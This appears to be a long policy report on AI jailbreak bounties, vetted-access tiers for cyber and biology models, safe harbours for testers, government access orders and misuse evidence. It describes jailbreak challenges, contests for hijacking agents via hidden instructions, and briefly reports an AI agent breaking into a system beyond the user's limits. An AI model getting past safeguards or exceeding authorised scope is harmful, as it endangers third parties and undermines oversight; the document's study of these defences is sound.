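The best-known case is curl, a free data-transfer program maintained by a small team and used by billions of devices. Its bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that more than 15 per cent of reports had once proved correct, but fewer than 5 per cent did in 2025. The team stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

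The problem was careless use of AI, not AI itself. In autumn 2025 the same team fixed dozens of bugs that a researcher had found with AI tools and checked before reporting. Ending payment may discourage careful researchers like him as well as people who send junk reports, though many such researchers work for reasons other than money.

A programme could also charge a small deposit and return it for any report made in good faith, or require newcomers to include a test that a computer can run to confirm the flaw. A deposit would exclude some poor or very young hunters, who are among the people a legal channel most needs to attract. An automatic test burdens honest hunters less, but it works better for flaws such as crashes, which are easy to reproduce, than for mistakes in the rules about who may see whose records, which often take a person to recognise.

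## Paying testers for jailbreaks of AI models

OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks when it opened its first bug bounty in 2023. Its rules put problems with the content of a model's answers "strictly out of scope", SC Media reported. The company explained that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechTarget. OpenAI and Anthropic now pay tens of thousands of dollars for certain jailbreaks, but the explanation was largely right, and the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks directly limits what the companies gain from paying for them.

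### From exclusion to private programmes

Anthropic began with invited testers. In August 2024, its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased safeguards. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Willison (2025) was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap.

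In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a revised system for a week. It offered no money at first, but after two days it announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, holding more than 300,000 chats and spending about 3,700 hours. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than it had promised.

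Participants in the open challenge succeeded where the invited testers had failed, but their task was easier. The revised system blocked fewer harmless requests than the first, there were eight questions instead of ten, and participants could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. So the result is weak evidence that open recruitment finds better testers.

In mid-2025 Anthropic was the only one of seven developers that paid for universal jailbreaks, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI followed in July with a bounty for biology jailbreaks of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for users, and opened a second round in August for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to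 the first team that did so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five.

In July 2026 OpenAI raised the reward to $50,000 and replaced these temporary rounds with an ongoing private programme. The main change was that the programme became permanent, since the GPT-5.5 round had already required an application and a non-disclosure agreement. In March, OpenAI (2026) had also opened a public bounty for safety problems such as attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, but that bounty still excluded jailbreaks.

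Anthropic's standing programme pays up to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post that criticises both companies' schemes as too narrow. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic added a separate channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the channel's terms and reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. 0DIN, a bounty run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, partly fills that gap. Its *Program Scope* covers models from more than a dozen developers, including those three.

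| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | Who can take part | What testers may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic challenge, February 2025 | Jailbreaks that answer eight chemical weapons questions | $20,000 | Anyone | Subject to Anthropic's disclosure policy |
| Anthropic biology programme | Universal jailbreaks on set biology questions | $35,000 | Experienced testers, by invitation or application | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
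| OpenAI biology programme | Universal jailbreaks on a set biology challenge | $50,000 | Applicants who give their affiliation and experience | Nothing, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic cyber channel | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Anyone | Findings, once Anthropic has agreed the timing |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Jailbreaks of many developers' models, with some topics excluded | $1,000 | No application listed | Not specified in its scope |

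A tester who breaks one of Anthropic's current safeguards can therefore be paid or be free to talk about it, but not both. 0DIN is broader than Anthropic's or OpenAI's programme, but its top reward for a jailbreak is a fiftieth of OpenAI's.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

Programmers can remove most software flaws by correcting an identifiable cause. A jailbreak works because a model or its classifier misjudges a request, so the developer usually has to train the system to judge better. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch, and that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

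The same document describes one repair. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Over about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests from honest users during ordinary coding. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the reported technique and may not hold for variations of it.

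Jailbreaks can also spread as text, so someone who reads one in a forum post may be able to use it without understanding why it works. Many work on more than one company's model. Stanford researcher Ruth Appel, quoted in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), says that models trained on similar data or built in similar ways often share flaws. If one developer buys a jailbreak and fixes only its own model, other companies' models may remain vulnerable to it.

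AI developers have two advantages over software makers when they run their models on their own servers. A new classifier protects every copy of the model at once, whereas a software update protects only the people who install it. Attackers also cannot examine the classifier to find out what was wrong, as they can with a software update. Neither advantage applies to open-weight models, since the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

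Buying a jailbreak prevents less harm when attackers have many others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite tests that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If attackers know 200 jailbreaks for a model and the developer buys and blocks one, they still have 199, and they would hardly notice even if the repair also blocked 50 close variants. If they know only two, blocking one removes half their supply. A bounty therefore helps most when a model is already hard to break, and a developer with weak safeguards would do better to copy defences that its competitors already use.

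Some fixes block more than the reported jailbreak. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines and that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, the developer should pay most for new kinds of jailbreak and little for the tenth variant of an old one.

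Developers can also use a bounty to measure how strong their safeguards are, even if the jailbreak has no good fix. Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. In the February 2025 challenge, participants found one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour test would find none about three times in four. The testers and safeguards were different, so the true odds could be better or worse, but 1,000 hours is a short test for a model with many users.

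### Whether rewards draw people away from misuse

In reporting on Anthropic's programme, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) made the usual argument that legal channels can draw people away from illicit ones. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has applied the same argument to jailbreaks, reasoning that a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on a black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid channel.

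Anthropic and OpenAI do not report on their programme pages whether any participants had previously published or sold jailbreaks, so the published results don't show whether the rewards changed anyone's behaviour or paid people who would have reported their findings anyway. The admission rules suggest that few participants came from criminal markets, since someone who sells to criminals is unlikely to apply with a real affiliation and a list of relevant experience.

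Prices offer only indirect evidence. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker less than $100 for the weakest of four leading models and more than $14,000 for the two strongest. The top rewards are well above $14,000, so finding a jailbreak for a strong model could be profitable. But $14,000 is a minimum, and the real cost may exceed the reward. The estimates also don't measure what a criminal buyer would pay for a jailbreak.

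The rewards matter even less to someone who wants the forbidden answer itself. That person can still try whichever model has the weakest safeguards, even if there is a bounty on a better-protected one.

A tester can also take the reward and keep using the jailbreak. Someone who sells a software flaw to its maker usually can't exploit it after users install the repair, but a developer's fix for a jailbreak may miss some variants, which the tester can still use or sell elsewhere. A non-disclosure agreement forbids this, though the developer would struggle to trace a variant back to the tester.

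People who mainly want money are unlikely to earn much from jailbreak testing. The February 2025 challenge paid an average of about $15 per hour of participants' time, and only four of the 339 participants received anything. A skilled hunter may earn more by finding ordinary software flaws, for which OpenAI pays up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

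Payments could more realistically win over people who give jailbreaks away. Shayne Longpre, an MIT researcher, says in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* that some jailbreakers share their methods on social media. Some of their readers may intend harm even if the jailbreakers don't. If more jailbreakers reported privately, people who want to misuse a model would have fewer working jailbreaks to copy. This would lower k, the harm multiplier in the formula for a channel's net effect, even if no criminal switched to the legal channel.

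People who post jailbreaks do it for fun and for credit, according to interviews with jailbreakers soon after ChatGPT came out. A private programme can be just as fun and also pays, but it forbids testers from taking public credit for what they find.

### The dispute over vetting and secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest in biology. A jailbreak that gets weapons advice from a widely used model could help anyone who reads it until the developer finds a fix, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that testers should keep quiet during that time. Vetting also limits who can practise jailbreaking. In an open challenge with an automatic grader, participants learn when a dangerous answer is detailed enough, which they could otherwise learn only by trying to follow it. Anthropic says it holds invitation-only rounds because a small group gets quicker feedback. Software bounties overwhelmed by AI-written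 reports suggest that slow feedback is a serious concern.

The main drawback of vetting is that it turns away talented amateurs. The best performer in the first public contests run by Gray Swan, which tests AI models for their developers, was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A lawyer with no record in security or biology might struggle to get into a private programme. The contests attracted a community of about 15,000 people, many times the number in Anthropic's challenge. Hobbyists are also the most likely to post their jailbreaking methods, so vetting excludes many of the people it is most important to bring into a legal channel.

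Others qualify but refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Other commenters complained that testers who sign have no recourse if the company rejects their report. Anthropic's terms bar testers from discussing a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. The agreements also don't make clear whether a tester may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

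Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let testers report to governments and other affected developers. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers including OpenAI. Still, permanent silence about every detail is hard to justify as a way to limit the spread of jailbreaks. The best argument for it is that a fix may miss variants, so even an old jailbreak could give someone a useful start. That justifies withholding the prompt, but hardly justifies stopping a tester from saying that a safeguard failed.

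Anthropic's cyber channel is already close to this proposal. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at an agreed time and tell other affected developers. But the channel pays nothing, and a jailbreak that helps with hacking may be less dangerous to publish than one that helps with biological weapons.

Through Gray Swan, amateurs such as lawyers or students can build the record they need to get into private testing programmes. The company's public contests use models with their safeguards on. Its private contests sometimes use models without safeguards, and admit only vetted people who have signed agreements. In October 2026 the company added exercises for beginners, training certificates and a way for top performers to be invited to do professional work. It was also running a contest with $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents through instructions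 hidden in web pages and other content.

The drawback is that the same exercises teach newcomers to get past safeguards, which increases the number of people who can do so. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate could become fairly competent without years of experience, but also that the pool of capable testers had shrunk as the work became more technical. A developer short of testers may reasonably accept some increase, but it should count the newcomers as a risk as well as a benefit.

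### Legal protection for independent testers

A tester outside any programme risks losing an account or being sued, because developers' terms of service generally forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors (2024) wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated plagiarism by its image generator. Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors drew largely on their own experience and conversations with colleagues. They acknowledged that this evidence left out anyone the rules had deterred entirely, so it cannot show how common the problem was.

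Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, which typically require prompt reporting and often 90 days of confidentiality. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts. Some companies already protected people who looked for ordinary security flaws, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted to end that discretion. They also noted that a company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal charges, and asked governments for guidance on that risk.

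Attackers might claim to be researchers to benefit from such promises. Longpre and colleagues argue convincingly that the legal promise would not protect someone who used a jailbreak to cause harm, because it depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards. The technical promise is riskier because a developer has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do with the answers.

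The researchers suggested two options. Universities or nonprofits could approve testers and take responsibility for any misuse through the accounts they authorise. Or the developer could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but offer an appeal with clear criteria, ideally with independent review. Attackers gain less by posing as testers under the appeal system, because they lose access before they can appeal. It also suits amateurs better, because they don't need an institution to vouch for them. However, wrongly suspended testers still lose time.

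Developers have adopted only part of this. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. More than two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that testers still could not be sure they were protected, because probing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules, and security programmes often exclude jailbreaks.

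### Getting a report to everyone affected

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a common system for reporting AI flaws. Stanford HAI describes its three parts: a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, legal protection for testers, and a coordination centre that would pass reports to every affected developer and track how each one responded. The centre would matter most for jailbreaks that work on several models.

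In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a tool that uses a tester's answers to at least six questions to prepare one report for all the developers, security bodies and incident databases concerned (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. At its release, the tool was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it.

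Developers have also begun to share information with each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to do this, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members actually share. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and takes account of how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find.

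A common scale would help because developers currently grade reports about their own products and have reasons to understate their severity. The Amazon report on Fable 5 led to the American licensing order of June 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In another case, a researcher published what he presented as a jailbreak of Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic found some of the answers had not come from the model and the rest contained only general public information. Anthropic may well have been right both times, but an outside grader's findings would have been more credible.

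Developers can also ignore a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. If they are right, a better reporting tool will not be enough unless developers also have a legal duty to respond or some protection when they do.

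## Setting access tiers and vetting users of AI models

Unlike a jailbreak bounty, tiered access loosens a model's safeguards for approved users, so its effect on misuse depends on how the developer chooses those users and how closely it monitors them.

In 2022, the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane used the term "structured access" for an arrangement in which a developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets people use it on conditions, instead of publishing it or keeping it private. Because users never hold a copy, they cannot remove the safeguards, and the developer can change the conditions later. *Asymmetry by Design* later applied the idea to cybersecurity. OpenAI opened its first programme of this kind in February 2026 to put its most capable models "in the hands of defenders first".

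### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offered a single level of access to the company's Opus and Sonnet models. The revised programme adds Mythos, its strongest line, and has three tiers. The upper two are for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and for red teams, who imitate real attackers. Anthropic sets these conditions:

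| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
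| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also accreditation, certificates or past reports | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the tier below blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Most programmers don't need vetted access, because the ordinary models will review code and repair known flaws. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage and election interference. It also forbids any request the user says is malicious.

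### One applicant's path through the programme

Ana, a fictional applicant, runs a penetration-testing firm with eight employees. Claude keeps refusing to write the exploits she needs, so she decides to apply for Red Team Access. Her firm's Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access, so she first has to open an account on Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for programmers. She then submits one application for the whole firm.

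For the identity check, she gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and proves who she is. An individual applying for Defense Access would show a passport or similar document and might have to take a live selfie.

Next Ana has to prove that her firm does security work. A testing firm can do this with a single credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Ana's firm has no such credential, so it needs four things: a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year.

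Ana also attests that the firm protects its accounts. Staff must log in with a phishing-resistant method and work on devices the firm controls, and the firm must limit outgoing network traffic and run background checks. Anthropic largely takes her word for this, though its software enforces some of the rules. For example, it won't activate the higher tiers for a group of users who can still log in with API keys, the long passwords that programs use.

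If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, Ana gets that while she waits for the rest, which may take more than two weeks because of high demand. But both tiers cover only work on the firm's own systems, and her business tests other people's. Using Claude in a service for clients requires a second approval, which has a target of about a week. Her staff must run the model and review the results, and clients may not prompt it or see its raw output. Selling the service without this approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

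Once a firm's application is approved, the applicant turns on access for the testers named in it. Claude then helps them write exploits, although its classifiers still block some permitted work by mistake. If a client asks for a denial-of-service test, the firm has to use something other than Claude.

Anthropic keeps the firm's data to check for misuse, and by default its staff must be able to review conversations that its automated systems flag. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

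The process checks Ana's identity much more thoroughly than her targets. Nothing in her application proves that a client agreed to a specific test, so if one of her testers points Claude at a stranger's server, Anthropic has to detect it from the conversation. In-house red teams must at least confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic is relying on their word too.

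The seat limits cap the number of users at each organisation, but not across the programme. If one user in 1,000 would misuse the access, a full team of 75 has about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one such person. A hundred full teams, with 7,500 users in total, would almost certainly include more than one.

### OpenAI's route to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber initially verified individuals' identities automatically and offered more permissive models by invitation only. In April 2026 the company added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes as more likely to help with legitimate security work. The model could also analyse software for flaws without the original source code. In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber and introduced Daybreak, the programme's current name.

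On August 10, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work and is open to organisations and individual adults. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including penetration testing and writing exploits. OpenAI now accepts applications for Red only from organisations.

Individuals in Blue must have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is logging in, so a stolen password alone would not be enough to get in. Organisations answer questions about their work and may have to pass a business check. Their administrators then choose which employees get access.

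Even a Red organisation needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November. By default, programs can reach the model only from network addresses that the customer has listed, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that OpenAI also monitors the model itself more closely for rule-breaking.

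That monitoring addresses a risk that vetting users cannot. An honest customer might ask an autonomous model to test one system, and the model might break into another. OpenAI's own agents did something similar to Hugging Face in July, and the company used a simulation of that incident to train GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a user sets. The risk grows with every legitimate user who gives a permissive model a difficult task.

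What each tier allows also changes as models improve. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but the stronger Astra models keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Blue members must therefore choose between the best general model with ordinary refusals and a weaker one that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working on loosening Astra's safeguards for Blue members.

### How far the tiers differ

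OpenAI compared its access tiers using a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with public access and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red members can use, completed 95.0 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber.

These figures understate how much Blue does, because the test leaves out the everyday defensive work OpenAI recommends it for. They also measure how often a model answers, not whether its answers are correct.

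In August, Red access seems to have reduced refusals more than it improved skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than the standard model at turning known flaws into working exploits. But it did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, and on a harder exploit-writing test, the standard model with Blue access scored highest under the usual limit on steps. An attacker who could jailbreak the standard model would therefore have gained much of what Red members had, so restricting Red access was only as effective as the standard model's safeguards.

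OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. If so, a stolen or fraudulent Red account now gives an attacker more capability than jailbreaking Astra would, and account security matters more than it did in August.

### Access for biologists

Biology programmes give more responsibility to the institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers its mainline models to organisations whose stated research fits their mission. To limit insider misuse, the terms call for channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and it generally has to cover third-party claims that result from misuse of its access.

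OpenAI also has a family of biology models, GPT-Rosalind, with its own two access tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery as the tier for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and Research as the tier for frontier biology. Laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate academic plan. In another scheme, OpenAI pays for trusted developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build defences against biological threats.

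OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. That makes sense if the main danger is an impostor, because OpenAI has vetted Research users more closely. It makes less sense if the danger is a trusted insider, like the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, because Research users have access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a company in the highest tier still faces the ordinary biology restrictions. This is sensible, because a certificate in penetration testing is no evidence that someone can be trusted with information about biological viruses.

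### Wide access or a small invited group

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with a small group of about 50 partners. Nolan (2026) named some of the largest in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. By early June, Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. OpenAI committed earlier to admitting large numbers of users through identity checks and what it calls objective criteria.

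The best argument for a small group is that a few organisations maintain software that almost everyone uses. When the maker of an operating system repairs a flaw, it protects every customer who installs the update, including those without access to the AI model. The first 50 partners may therefore provide much of the benefit. Each later partner adds less protection but about the same risk of a leak as each earlier one. Anthropic says Glasswing gave defenders time to repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

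One argument for wide access is that once attackers have a comparable model, they can use it on any hospital, town council or small supplier. Operating system makers cannot fix mistakes in how those places set up their own networks, so someone has to find those mistakes locally. Invitations also favour organisations that already know the developer. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, the version Glasswing began with, and a small charity's volunteer maintainer is unlikely to lobby as successfully. Published criteria at least let outsiders see what they need to qualify.

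Both companies' criteria are less objective than that argument requires. Anthropic warns that meeting its listed conditions does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Both companies also sell the access they ration, so they have commercial reasons to widen it and to favour large customers.

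Which case is stronger depends on how long attackers will lack a similar model. Starting with a small group does little harm if defenders have a year's lead, because the most important repairs can come first, but with only a few weeks, most defenders would still be waiting for access when the attacks began. The two companies' approaches have become more similar. Anthropic opened its strongest models to applicants six months after starting Glasswing, while OpenAI has made GPT-6 Cyber available to only some of its Red customers.

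A developer can also give people a model's results without letting them use the model freely. Since August 2026, Anthropic's business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they cannot ask it for an exploit. This is close to the witnessed dose in drug treatment, and it allows much wider access for a given level of risk. Some risk remains because a precise description of an unrepaired flaw is useful to an attacker, and anybody can copy open-source code and present it as their own.

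### Governments as gatekeepers

A government can override a company's access tiers. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released them. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company cut off all users, including American defenders.

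Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added a stricter classifier, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised to let the government test future models and their safeguards before release.

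On June 26, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each one. OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not that the government would approve each customer. In its own announcement, OpenAI described this more mildly, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from sending a list to asking permission. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

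The short restriction ended on July 9, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after the Commerce Department and the White House had agreed, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*. An executive order from early June asks companies to submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* describes this as voluntary, though the events of that month gave companies a strong reason to comply. The government also continues to help review every application for Specialized Access in Anthropic's programme.

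Governments could reasonably help vet users, since intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign service. Nationality is a much cruder test. The June order as written would have let an American extortionist keep using Fable 5 but not a German hospital's security team. Governments would make better use of what they know by reviewing the few organisations that want the most dangerous capabilities than by restricting access by nationality.

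### The cost to defenders left outside

Two days after the June order, 54 security professionals asked the government to withdraw it. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, quotes their warning that taking the best capabilities from defenders without good reason "is dangerous" while adversaries advance. Some signatories work for companies that sell security products, so they also had a commercial interest. But their main factual claim, that other available models could do the same work, matches Anthropic's own tests. If that claim is right, the ban did little to limit what attackers could do.

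Ordinary vetting does less harm to each person but affects more people. In August, many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). An experienced freelance penetration tester can get Defense Access from Anthropic or Blue from OpenAI, but both companies reserve penetration testing for organisations in a higher tier. A registered firm with a single recent CVE credit has a better chance of reaching that tier than a freelancer with twenty years of experience. Companies probably choose such rules because they are easy to check, but they measure paperwork as much as trustworthiness.

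Exclusion can also distort competition. A security company with a permissive model may find flaws and build products that a rival without one cannot, and customers will move to it for that reason alone. Developers can reduce this distortion by letting approved companies use the models to serve others. OpenAI has partners who use its restricted models for clients without giving those clients access. This protects more organisations but makes them depend on the firms OpenAI has chosen.

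The rules also exclude many of the young offenders who might give up illicit activity if they had a legal channel, because OpenAI admits nobody under 18 and Anthropic expects background checks in its upper tiers.

### The dispute over participants' data

Monitoring requires data, and data from security work is unusually sensitive because a tester's conversations may contain a client's source code, network layout and unrepaired flaws. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI does not automatically grant zero retention, under which it would delete the data instead of storing it, to users with Daybreak access.

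In late October 2026, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on their personal accounts to improve its models, including its safeguards against misuse, even if they had set their accounts not to share data. Johnson reports that members were angry because they feared OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, who leads safety work at OpenAI, replied that members could still refuse to let the company train on their Daybreak sessions. If they did, he said, OpenAI would use the data it still collected only to prevent abuse.

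The distinction is reasonable, but members cannot easily check that OpenAI keeps to it. A classifier needs examples of attacks to learn to recognise them, and some of the best are the methods these researchers make a living from. If they suspect that a vetted programme will use their methods for training, some will do their most original work on a model they can run themselves, where no developer can monitor it. A company could reduce that risk by stating in the contract how it may use the data, how long it may keep it and who can audit the arrangement.

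Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. That would ease concern about one company holding details of thousands of unfixed flaws, provided Anthropic can still examine the records when something looks wrong.

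## How restricted AI access leaks and where blocked users go

Anthropic's misuse records are the best public evidence on whether criminals and spies have reached its most restricted models. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable, its strongest generally available model, or on Mythos, which only selected organisations could then use. The hackers it describes used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which have weaker safeguards. The report also covers other misuse, from fraud to weapons development, and its only case involving Fable was a Chinese AI company's attempt to copy the model's abilities.

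This is limited evidence that restricted access works. The cases end in August 2026, before Anthropic added Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program in October, so they cannot show how well the present tiers work. Comparing models also doesn't separate vetted from unvetted users, because the programme already gave approved users looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet.

### Why no cyber misuse turned up on the strongest models

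The case involving Fable gives some support to the idea that strong safeguards may have kept attackers out. Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, wanted to train its own model on Fable's answers to hacking problems, but Anthropic's safeguards interfered so much that it gave up. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is a single case, and Anthropic is judging its own product, but Zhipu probably wouldn't have switched if the safeguards had made no difference.

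Another possibility is that the models had too few users for too short a time. Mythos went only to invited organisations. Fable came out in June, but the American licensing order soon interrupted access, so the public had it for only about nine weeks of the nine months the cases cover. If one user in 10,000 would misuse a model, there would be a 78 per cent chance of finding no misusers among 2,500 users, even without safeguards.

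Or somebody may have misused the models without Anthropic noticing. Skilled attackers hide what they are doing, and a group of outsiders used an early version of Mythos for two weeks before the press reported it.

| Explanation | Blocked attempts | As the number of users grows | When testers imitate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | Many, often followed by a move to another model | Misuse stays rare | The model refuses |
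| Few users | Few | Misuse grows in step | The model sometimes helps, and monitors notice |
| Undetected abuse | Few or many | Victims trace attacks to accounts that nobody has banned | The model helps, and monitors miss it |

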